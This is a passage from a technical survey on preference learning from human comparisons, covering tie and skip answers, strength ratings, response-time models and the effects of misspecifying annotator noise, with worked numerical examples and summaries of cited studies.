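The third probability is whatever the first two leave over. If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the logistic choice model returns. With δ = 1, the answers divide as follows:

| Utility gap | Picks the better option | Picks the worse option | "About equal" | Picks the worse option if forced to choose |
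|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% for each option | – | 46% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Letting people answer "too close" reduces right choices as well as wrong ones. At a gap of 1, wrong choices fall from 27% to 12% of answers, and right choices fall from 73% to 50%. Of the choices people still make, 81% are right.

Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their simulations and found that the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. The drop in wrong answers was guaranteed because the simulated users answered according to the formulas above, but faster learning was not guaranteed, because the learner also received fewer definite answers. It is less clear whether real people would produce the same benefit, since participants in the accompanying user studies always had to choose.

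The five people who judged walking robots for Kadokawa and colleagues had a "Can't decide" button. At the smallest gaps, they were undecided 60% of the time and right in just over 80% of the remaining cases. A gap of 0.85 and a δ of 1.6 would roughly reproduce those percentages, so a δ of 1 isn't an unreasonable assumption. This fit doesn't test the model, though, because two adjustable numbers can fit most pairs of percentages.

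### What a tie answer teaches

Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that two options are tied or that one of them is better by 3, but doesn't know which. If the person has to choose one, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen in both cases, so the learner learns nothing from the answer about the size of the gap. If the person can also answer "about equal", they do so 46% of the time when the options are tied and 10% of the time when they aren't. That answer raises the probability of a tie from 50% to 82%, and any other answer lowers it to 37%.

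To measure how much "about equal" answers help, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations with a learner that ignored them. Using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and Fetch environments but made very little difference in the abstract control problem.

A tie answer is informative only if the learner couldn't have predicted it. Every owner of the kitchen robot is likely to call 4.9 and 5.1 m/s about equal, so the learner learns almost nothing about the preferred speed from that answer. Allowing ties also only partly fixes volume removal. A question with two identical options no longer gets the highest possible score, but with δ = 1 it scores 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three answers. In the simulations that allowed ties, information gain still led to faster learning than volume removal.

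Tie answers also help to explain split votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that look identical when everyone has to choose:

| Population | Vote under forced choice | Answers "neither" when allowed to | One person's two forced answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but at random | 50–50 | 0% | 50% |
| Two equal camps with firm, opposite tastes | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
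| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 100% | 50% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the firm camps but can't separate the first population from the third. Offering "neither" as an answer separates those two. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues had a program decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the system or ask further questions. The program did little better than chance with forced choices alone, and it made all three decisions reliably only when it had both repeated answers and the option to abstain.

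### Skipping a question

A skip button is simpler, because the learner discards the comparison. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, added one after having trouble with real users. They had trained a reward model on ten earlier robot tasks so that it could learn a new task from about a twentieth as many answers as a leading method used. That made human teachers practical, since most people are willing to answer a hundred questions but not thousands.

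The learner chose questions on which several reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical to users. Some pairs differed only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such pairs "instead of providing noisy answers", and also asked a larger share of randomly chosen questions. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell from their results how much skipping helped. On the object-handling tasks, users found their method easier than the older one. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the earlier training, which led the robot to interact with objects and so made its behaviour easier to tell apart.

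If an active learner discards a skip, its beliefs don't change, so its selection rule may choose the same question again. Bıyık and colleagues had to remove such questions from the list when they tested a learner that ignored tie answers.

#### The bias from ignoring skips

If people skip comparisons for reasons unrelated to the gap, ignoring the skips wastes only time. In the labelling procedure for *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that answers questions using a web browser, labellers flag a question that makes no sense or that the model should not answer, and then skip the comparison. A designer can safely drop these skips, and would be wrong to count them as ties.

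But people mostly skip close comparisons because they are close, so the remaining answers make preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose people skip whenever the tie model, with δ = 1, would have them answer "about equal". At a true gap of 1, 81% of the remaining answers favour the better option, and a learner that fits the ordinary logistic choice model to them will estimate a gap of 1.43. At a true gap of 3, it will estimate 3.9. These estimates are 43% and 30% too high, so the relative sizes of the gaps are wrong too.

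Collecting more answers doesn't remove this bias. The learner can correct it by dividing the probability of each choice by the probability that the person answers at all, but this requires a model of when people skip. With such a model, the learner might as well use the skips as evidence.

Skips can distort pooled data even more. If nine annotators skip a pair and the tenth prefers the first response, a dataset without the skips records a unanimous preference, so a developer should at least store the skips.

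### Choosing the easier of two comparisons

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *distinguishability query*, which lets a person avoid a close comparison and still state a preference. The person sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better movement in that pair only.

Suppose the pairs are A and B, and C and D. If the person finds the first pair easier and prefers A, the learner concludes that

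utility of A − utility of B > |utility of C − utility of D|

An ordinary comparison would show only that the left side is positive. This answer also shows that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference between C and D, whichever of those two is preferred.

That matters when a system has to take risks. Suppose someone ranks three outcomes as good, mediocre and bad. The ranking doesn't determine whether a robot should accept a 50–50 gamble between good and bad or take a certain mediocre result. The gamble is better only if the gap between good and mediocre is larger than the gap between mediocre and bad, and a distinguishability query can present those two pairs for comparison.

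Feng and colleagues select queries with a rule that trades off how informative a query is against how easy it is to answer. Both halves of the question affect that tradeoff. Deciding which pair is easier is difficult when the two are equally hard, and that half of the answer adds no information when everyone would choose the same pair. The researchers report faster learning from less data and questions that people find easier, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most.

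People seem able to answer questions about ease, at least for images. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators judged which of two images of written characters was easier to label. One annotator found this easier than labelling the images for the first two questions, but difficult for the third.

Inferring a stronger preference from an easier comparison is more doubtful. As with the phone plans, a pair can be easier because it involves less of a tradeoff, even if its utility gap is smaller. Someone who honestly names that pair as easier would mislead the learner about which preference is stronger. A distinguishability query also takes longer to read. With chatbot responses as long as those in the mouse-tracking study, it would contain about 540 words and produce a preference on only half of that text.

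### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A more common way to measure strength is to ask for it directly. The tie model can accommodate this with a second cut-off, above which the person answers "much better" instead of "slightly better".

The weakness is that people put the cut-off in different places. If the gap is 2 for two people, one might say "much better" when the difference seems larger than 1, and the other only when it seems larger than 3. The first will call the better option "much better" 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, although their preferences are equally strong.

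In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues deal with this by comparing each annotator's ratings only with that annotator's other ratings. They trained a reward model on MultiPref to predict larger gaps for a person's "clear" preferences than for the same person's "slight" ones. On a benchmark, this model scored 0.6 percentage points higher than one trained on the choices alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the ratings are noisy. The method also needs both kinds of rating from the same person, and the uneven mix of labels limits how often they are available. When they measured strength by the agreement among a pair's four annotations, the gain was 3 points, but this requires several judgments of every pair.

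Ratings can even do harm if a program treats them as numbers. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that a program that adds up scores can rank options better if it ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose people pick the better option 73% of the time and say "slightly" and "much" equally often. In the paper's model, scoring "slightly" as 1 and "much" as 2 requires about 14% more answers to reach the same accuracy than counting every choice as 1.

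This follows from a strong assumption in the model of Xu and colleagues, which is that the gap affects which option a person picks but not how strongly they say they prefer it. The ratings therefore add only noise. They also found support for plain choices in a dataset of film ratings. But in the retest of chatbot comparisons, people repeated "much better" answers somewhat more often than "slightly better" ones, which suggests that such ratings contain at least some information.

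### When "about equal" doesn't mean a small gap

People's thresholds for calling a tie differ too. At a gap of 1, someone with a δ of 0.5 answers "about equal" 20% of the time, and someone with a δ of 2 does so 68% of the time. A learner that assumes δ = 1 for both will infer that the first person cares more than the second. Bıyık and colleagues tested a learner that estimated each simulated user's δ, which varied between 0 and 2, along with the weights. It learned more slowly than one that was given δ, but faster than one whose users could not answer "about equal".

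Saravanan and colleagues point out that an undecided answer may also be a tie, a refusal or a sign that the person can't compare the options. The child's indecision between a bicycle and a pony, for example, doesn't show that the two are almost exactly equal in value. Separate buttons for "about equal" and "I can't compare these" would distinguish some of these cases if people used them as intended.

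The most practical worry is that annotators can use "about equal" to avoid thinking. Someone paid a fixed amount per comparison can choose it without reading either response. If an annotator does this on 20% of questions, whatever the gap, the share of ties at a gap of 3 rises from 10% to 28%. A learner that used only that share to estimate the gap, with δ = 1, would get about 1.6.

However, forcing this annotator to choose only replaces careless ties with careless guesses, half of which will be right by luck. Careless ties are easier to catch, because a designer can include a few comparisons with an obvious winner and see who calls them equal.

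## Using response time as part of the answer

Ratings such as "much better" require people to judge how strong their own preferences are. A learner can also estimate strength from response times, which take no extra effort to collect. Response times help most with easy questions, where choices alone reveal little about the size of the utility gap. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop that offers users one product at a time. Users skip almost everything, so the shop can't tell from the choices alone which products they mildly dislike and which they would never buy, but users tend to skip faster the more they dislike a product.

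In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, a person picks the better option 98% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 4. Twenty answers will probably contain no mistakes at either gap, so the choices look the same. But the mean decision time is 0.48 at a gap of 2 and 0.25 at a gap of 4, so the decision times from 20 answers are usually enough to tell the two gaps apart.

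### From choices and times to a utility gap

Suppose the learner records a choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The drift-diffusion formulas then give a mean choice of tanh(av) and a mean decision time of (a/v) × tanh(av). Dividing the first by the second leaves

mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

If someone picks the first option all ten times and takes 0.5 units of time on average, the estimated gap is 1/0.5 = 2. If they take 0.25 units on average, the estimate is 4. With choices alone, the gap that best fits ten identical answers is infinite.

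The formula gives the gap divided by the threshold. For a single person this doesn't matter much, because dividing all their gaps by the same number doesn't change their favourite option. When the gap is a weighted sum of feature differences, the learner can compute this ratio for each question and estimate the weights by ordinary linear regression.

Response times also change which questions are most informative. If z is the choice and t the decision time, the log-likelihood of one answer is avz − v²t/2, plus a term that doesn't depend on v. Its curvature in v is t, so the Fisher information about the gap equals the mean decision time. The table applies this to the size of a single weight, with a = 1. The last two columns compare each question with the best one for a learner that uses only choices:

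| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Information from choices alone | Information from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 88% | 96% | 173% |
| 1.2 | 92% | 100% | 228% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% | 439% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 5% | 910% |

(The best gap for choices alone is 1.2 here instead of 2.4 because a threshold of 1 corresponds to β = 2.)

When response times are recorded along with choices, questions keep getting more informative as the gap between the options grows, at least in the model, whereas with choices alone a question can be too easy. In practice, the differences in time eventually become too small to measure. Response times add almost nothing for near ties, so recording them doesn't make "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" a better question.

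Response times reveal the size of the gap in value between two options, but not which option is better. They can still help the learner decide how much to trust a choice, because a fast answer suggests a large gap, and people rarely make mistakes when the gap is large.

### Finding the best option in limited time

Li and colleagues apply the formula to a *linear bandit* problem. The learner has a list of options described by features, and a fixed amount of the person's time to find the best one. In each of several phases, it asks questions until that phase's time runs out, estimates the weights, and drops the options with the lowest estimated utility.

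They compared three versions of this learner. The first used only choices and ignored closeness when selecting questions. The second also used only choices but favoured near ties, to make up for how little choices reveal on easy questions. The third used both choices and response times, and ignored closeness when selecting questions.

In a test with artificial preferences, each learner asked 50 questions. One used only choices and ignored how close the options were. Its mistakes fell as preferences got stronger, then rose. Another favoured near ties, which helped at moderate strengths, but the researchers gave it the true weights and did not count the extra time that near ties take. The learner that used response times still did better than both, especially when preferences were strong.

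Li and colleagues then took three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated further answers from it. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of naming the wrong option as best. The learner that favoured near ties did worst, because it now had to estimate which questions were close and those questions used up more of the available time.

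This is evidence against seeking near ties when time is limited, even for a learner that can't use response times. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the gains from using response times could be smaller with real people.

### When each question appears only once

The simple ratio works best when the learner can average several answers to the same question, but reward models usually train on many different comparisons, each with few answers. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the mean decision time for each pair. Errors in the predicted times carry over to the estimated gaps. If the true gap is 2, a predicted time that is 10% too long makes the estimated gap 9% too small.

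Their solution starts with a rough estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from choices alone. With a = 1, the final estimate r minimises the average of

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × r₀ − predicted time × r)²

If r₀ is close to r, the terms with the predicted time nearly cancel. In the example, if r₀ is 1.8 and the predicted time is still 10% too long, the final estimate is 1.98, so two errors of 10% combine into an error of 1%. Statisticians call this property *Neyman orthogonality*.

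For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the weights when the learner uses only choices, but only linearly with their method. They also ran simulations with 2,000 pairs and a neural network as the true reward. Raising the threshold made the simulated people more consistent. *Regret* is the utility lost by following the estimates:

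| | Choices alone | Times, without the correction | Times, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, threshold 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, threshold 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, threshold 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, threshold 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

The correction clearly improved estimates of the gap sizes but made little difference to picking the better option, where most of the benefit came from using response times at all. Sawarni and colleagues also found lower error and regret with pairs of AI-generated images, but they simulated the choices and response times using an existing scoring model.

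### Using only the order of response times

ResponseRank, the method by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids converting seconds into utility. It works in three steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, for example by putting each annotator's answers in a separate group.
2. Sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. Train the reward model to prefer the chosen options and to predict larger gaps for faster answers.

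A comparison that is alone in its group is treated exactly as in the logistic choice model, so a developer can include answers without recorded times by giving each its own group.

In simulations where the groups worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a model trained on choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data. A method that converted times directly into gaps, ignoring the differences in speed, did worse than the model trained on choices alone.

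The real response times in MultiPref did not help, but the ranking method is probably not the reason. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead ranked comparisons by how much annotators agreed, they needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the choice-only model's benchmark score.

### Real choices between money now and money later

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested a related method on real choices and real times. Their learner minimises the average of

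½ × time × r² − choice × r

For a single question, the minimum is again mean choice divided by mean time. The method requires only a formula for how that ratio depends on preferences, so it also works for some other models of decision-making. For example, in a drift-diffusion model where evidence starts at a random point instead of zero, the ratio is still v/a if the starting points average zero. A steady leaning, for example a habit of choosing the option on the left, would bias the ratio.

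The data came from 100 people who chose between some money immediately and $10 later. Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 answers and used it to predict the remaining 40 or so. The model that used response times got 6.3% of choices wrong, compared with 7.5% for the model that used choices alone, or about half a mistake fewer per person. A *race model*, in which evidence for each option builds up separately, got 12.2% wrong even with response times.

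Using response times also raised the estimated patience of almost 90% of the participants. Echenique and colleagues trust these estimates more because they come from the model that predicted choices better.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose 70% of people prefer option A by 1 and 30% prefer option B by 4, all with a threshold of 1. The average gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so B is better on average. But 62% of answers favour A, and a logistic choice model fitted to them puts A ahead by 0.24. The simple ratio also wrongly puts A ahead, by 0.38, because people with weak preferences take longer and so count for more.

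*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* solves this by converting each answer into a gap before averaging. With a threshold of 1, a choice after 0.25 units of time counts as a gap of 3.0, a choice after 0.5 units as 1.0, and a choice after 1 unit as 0.16. Each value is a very inaccurate estimate on its own, but the paper proves that their average approaches the true average gap for any mix of people. The method works even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person. The learner can estimate the threshold from the same data, mainly from the fastest answers.

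The researchers tested this on data from the same experiment, in which people chose between money now and money later. They pooled answers from 98 people as if they were anonymous and tried to recover the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 answers, the weights estimated using response times pointed about 4° away from that average, compared with 6° to 7° using choices alone. Both were close, so the practical gain was small in this population.

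Response times may also help a model adapt to someone new. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a transformer that infers a person's weights from examples in its input, without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version can remain biased however many choices it is given, and report that adding response times fixes this. The bias arises because the transformer's summary of the choices levels off as preferences get stronger. Logistic regression on enough of the new person's answers would avoid this bias, so the proof doesn't show that choices are insufficient in general.

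### When response times mislead

The formulas use decision time, but a computer usually records the total time, including reading and interruptions. This table shows how the simple ratio changes when the gap is 4 and the correct estimate is also 4:

| Problem | Estimate | Methods that help |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer includes an extra 1 unit of non-decision time | 0.8 | *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates a constant delay; Sawarni and colleagues limit the effect of small errors in it |
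| Reading takes 5 units for one pair and 10 for another | 0.19 and 0.10 | Kaufmann and colleagues compare texts of similar length |
| One answer in ten takes 5 units because of an interruption | 1.4 | Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of times; Sawarni and colleagues can cap long times |
| The person's threshold is 2 instead of 1 | 2 | Kaufmann and colleagues compare each person only with themselves; Echenique and colleagues can estimate each person's threshold |

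A constant delay is the least harmful of these if the goal is only to find the best option. It makes every gap look smaller but mostly keeps the gaps in the same order. When Li and colleagues used total times instead of decision times, their learner performed about as well.

Reading time is a worse problem because it varies between questions. In the table, the same preference looks twice as strong when the texts take half as long to read. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests adding text length as a feature. This feature might capture how length affects the comparison itself, but it doesn't subtract reading time from the response time.

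Careless fast answers are especially risky when the learner converts each answer separately. With a threshold of 1, a click after 0.1 units counts as a gap of 9, as much as nine choices made after 0.5 units combined. If hurried annotators tend to click on the left, a few of them could noticeably shift the average.

Differences in caution matter when a learner pools answers from several people. If two people have the same utility gap but one has twice the threshold, the ratio makes the cautious person's preference look half as strong, while choices alone make it look twice as strong. Echenique and colleagues point out that the two estimates together determine the gap and the threshold, but this requires enough answers from each person.

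Anonymous answers can't be used to estimate each person's threshold. If thresholds vary, the estimate in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* approaches the lowest threshold in the population as data accumulate. If the lowest is 0.5, a choice made after 0.25 time units by someone with a threshold of 1 counts as a gap of 0.31 instead of 3.0. The paper recommends estimating separate thresholds for known groups, such as annotators who use different interfaces.

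The encouraging results with real people come from quick choices about money. For long chatbot responses, the test on MultiPref found no benefit, but the recorded times included more than the choice itself. A fairer test would record when the annotator finishes reading and when they choose, before asking for anything else. The mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues shows that an interface can record reading separately. The boundary between reading and deciding would still be unclear, however, when annotators go back to check a response.

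## Assuming the wrong level of noise

The usual assumption that β = 1 can be far off even for people who follow the logistic choice model exactly.

Suppose the learner knows that two options differ by 1 in utility, but not which is better. If the true β is 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time, so one answer should shift the odds to e¹, or 2.7 to 1, in favour of the chosen option. A learner that assumes β = 5 shifts them to e⁵, or 148 to 1, so it assigns a 99.3% probability to the chosen option being better, even though the person picks the worse one 27% of the time.

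If the assumed β is too low, the learner asks too many questions. Here each learner repeats the question until it is at least 95% sure, and the answers are independent:

| Assumed β (true value 1) | Lead that one option needs | Average number of questions | Chance that the final order is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 answer | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 answers | 6 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 15 answers | 32 | over 99.99% |

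### When the error cancels out

In this example the learner knew the size of the gap. Usually it has to estimate the weights, and then a wrong β may do no harm. Only the product of β and the gap affects choices, so weights of 3 and 4 with β = 1 predict the same answers to every question as weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with β = 5.

A learner that can choose weights of any size therefore compensates for assuming the wrong β by rescaling its weights. If the true weights are 3 and 4 and the true β is 1, a learner that assumes β = 5 will settle on 0.6 and 0.8. It still ranks all the options correctly and predicts the person's answers well. The error matters only if the size of the weights is used for something else, such as comparing one person's gains with another's losses.

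Some learners can't compensate, because their designers fix the length of the weights, for example by requiring the squares to add up to 1. Take the robot arm again, with true weights of 0.6 for distance from the stove and 0.8 for distance from people, and a true β of 1. Half of the questions offer one extra unit of distance from the stove, and the other half one extra unit of distance from people. With unlimited answers, the best-fitting weights are:

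| Assumed β | Weight on the stove | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

With β = 5, the learner expects almost no mistakes, but the person picks the option farther from the stove only 65% of the time. Smaller weights would explain this, but the length of the weight vector is fixed, so the learner fits the answers best by shrinking the stove weight and letting the people weight grow. It estimates that the person cares six times as much about people as about the stove, when the true ratio is 1.3, and more answers won't correct this error. Assuming too low a β hardly changes the result.

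A strong prior on the size of the weights has a similar effect at first, but enough answers will overcome it unless it rules out the necessary sizes.

### The effect on which questions the learner asks

The assumed β also enters the calculation of information gain. Here are three questions for which the learner knows the size of the gap, again with a true β of 1:

| | Close call | Moderate question | Extreme question |
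|---|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Learner's probability that the first option is better | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Information gain with the true β | 0.04 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Information gain if the learner assumes β = 5 | 0.61 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Information gain if the learner assumes β = 0.2 | 0.002 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.04 bits |

The moderate question is the best one to ask. A learner that assumes β = 5 predicts that the person will find the close call easy, so it selects the close call instead and then gives the answer far too much weight. Information gain is supposed to help a learner avoid near ties, but it can't if the assumed β is much too high.

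A learner that assumes β = 0.2 expects reliable answers only to extreme comparisons, so it asks the question with a gap of 10, even though it can already predict the answer fairly well. It loses about half of the information it could have gained, much less than the other learner loses.

### Fitting β to each person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a wrong β worsened learning from three types of feedback. The task was to cross a grid of tiles in four colours, each with its own value. A person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or watch a planned route and choose where to stop it. The learner had to infer the four values, which formed a vector of fixed length, as in the robot-arm example.

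In the simulations, one learner always assumed β = 1. A second began by estimating β from 20 pieces of feedback about known colour values, and a third knew the true β. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better routes than the default and did about as well as the true value. When people were more reliable than the default assumed, the default made the inferred colour values less accurate, but the routes were still good.

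This asymmetry arises because assuming a high β makes mistakes very improbable. If someone never errs, the true reward function explains their answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If they do err, the probability of the wrong answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A mistake at a gap of 1 has a probability of 27% with β = 1 but 0.7% with β = 5, so a learner that assumes the higher value rejects the true reward function to explain the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when no good estimate is available.

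They also let the learner choose which type of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative type when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when people were noisy, even when both types had the same β. A person demonstrating a route can choose from a large number of routes, many of them uninformative, while a comparison can limit the choice to two informative ones.

When a learner can choose among several types of feedback, a wrong β can lead it to request the wrong type as well as misread the response. To separate these effects, the researchers corrected β in one step at a time. In one test, the learner assumed β = 1 throughout, while the true values were 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. Using the correct β to choose queries was particularly important there, because the learner could then request comparisons. In another test, the learner overestimated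 β for every type, and demonstrations were the most reliable. Using the correct β to interpret responses mattered more in that test.

Finally, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of colour values, which the researchers assigned. The demonstrations were deliberately awkward, with slippery controls and time pressure. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mix of feedback that the learner selected (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, since the 35 trials came from only seven people.

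For comparisons alone, fitting β made no significant difference. The screen showed how many steps each route spent on each colour, so participants could almost work out the answer, and they made few mistakes. The study therefore supports fitting β when feedback is hard to give, but it didn't test whether fitting β helps when real people answer near ties.

### How far a small error can spread

Nobody will ever know β exactly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a badly wrong reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for demonstrations, allowing for any kind of error in the model.

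They first proved that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, yet whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. The hypothetical person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick numbers in a tiny interval, but only if they have one particular extreme preference. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the single observed choice falls inside it, that choice is overwhelming evidence of the extreme preference, and the learner fails to infer that preference.

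Real people are unlikely to differ from a model at exactly the points that the learner happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition that excludes such cases, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. The condition also requires a minimum amount of curvature, c, in the logarithm of the choice probabilities. Then

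expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Better models of people therefore guarantee better rewards, although the divergence has to fall by three quarters to halve the error that the bound allows. The bound is also weak if c is small. For comparisons with a single weight, that curvature is the Fisher information, which is close to zero both for near ties by similarity and for questions with an obvious winner.

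Their experiments showed the same gradual relationship. In grid worlds, they simulated people who were shortsighted or underestimated chance, and in a lunar-landing game, they simulated pilots who misjudged the engine or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players of the landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation.

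These results are reassuring about small errors, but assuming β = 5 when the true value is 1 is a large one. The measure also counts harmless errors in the reward parameters. Halving every weight, for example, counts as a large error but doesn't change which option is best.

### Estimating noise from several annotators

If annotators all want the same thing, their choices can show which of them are noisier. If one annotator picks the better response 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time on the same question, the first has twice the β of the second. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) uses this to estimate the ratios between annotators' β values without any calibration data, but the overall level of β remains unknown.

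Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate every worker's β along with the rewards, and fix the overall scale by convention. On 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, their model ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that gave everyone the same β. The dataset already excluded workers who failed easy questions, which may explain the small gain. On a smaller set of judgments about text difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The advantage grew much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, and shrank when there were too few answers to estimate each worker's β.

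Unlike a face's true age, preferences vary from person to person, so this method would give someone with a firm minority taste a low or even negative β. A system that weights people by reliability would then ignore or reverse that person's answers.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, make a similar assumption. They alternate between estimating the true label of each pair of responses and estimating how often each annotator gives that label. They argue that this doesn't penalise annotators who receive many ambiguous pairs. I doubt it fully protects them, because the model assigns each annotator the same error rates on close pairs as on obvious ones.

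*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a single β per person is also a simplification, because it stays the same in every context. Someone may judge computer code reliably but poetry badly.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) instead gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely the chosen response is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the learner lowers β accordingly. In the main test, three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. A model trained with these adjusted values answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with about 2% for models trained with any fixed β. Lowering β equally for all comparisons doesn't help if most of the labels are wrong. But the researchers generated the labels themselves, and the method worked only for biases that the language model could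 recognise, so the improvement came largely from that model's bias estimates.

### Calibration questions

To find the actual level of β, the learner needs at least one quantity in known units, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes known payments in the options. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the fitted coefficient on dollars is β. For example, if β is 0.5 and the fitted coefficient on each metre of distance from the stove is 1, a metre is worth $2. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates a utility function and the level of noise together, which is possible once the utility function has a fixed scale, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

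Another way to estimate β is to assign people a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their colour values, and see how often they choose correctly. The most informative gap is again the one at which people are right about 92% of the time. Twenty answers at that gap estimate β with a standard error of about a third of its value, which is rough but good enough to avoid a fivefold error. But people may apply an assigned goal more or less consistently than their own preferences.

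Companies that buy annotations often use *golden questions*, which have known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have one clearly better option and look like ordinary questions. In a test with 90 annotators, such questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". But clear questions measure β poorly, so golden questions mainly catch people who aren't trying. At a gap of 5, people with β = 1 are right 99.3% of the time and people with β = 2 almost always, so twenty questions would rarely distinguish them.

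Repeating a question measures noise relative to the person's own preferences, so it needs no known answer. If someone gives the same answer to a repeated question 61% of the time, the formula for reversals implies that they pick the better option 73% of the time, so β times the gap is 1. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests also changing the wording and the order of the options, and giving less weight to annotators whose answers change.

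*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares repeating questions with having an expert check the answers. On three of four datasets, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 answers per annotator, because so many pairs were close that careful and careless annotators looked alike. Repeating questions generally required fewer answers. However, the calculation assumes that careful annotators are equally likely to repeat their answer on every pair. If all the repeated pairs had a gap of 0.2 and β were 1, a perfectly careful annotator would agree with themselves only 50.5% of the time, and the formula would classify nearly all their work as random guessing. A designer should therefore repeat questions with a range of gaps and compare annotators only on pairs of similar difficulty.

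## Assuming the wrong kind of noise under active selection

A learner that assumes the wrong β can often compensate by rescaling its weights. Rescaling doesn't help if the assumed noise has the wrong *shape*, meaning that the model misstates how people's error rate changes with the utility gap. Then no set of weights predicts the answers to every question correctly. The learner settles on the weights that fit best on average across the questions it asked, so its weights depend on which questions those were. More answers to the same questions only make it more certain of those weights.

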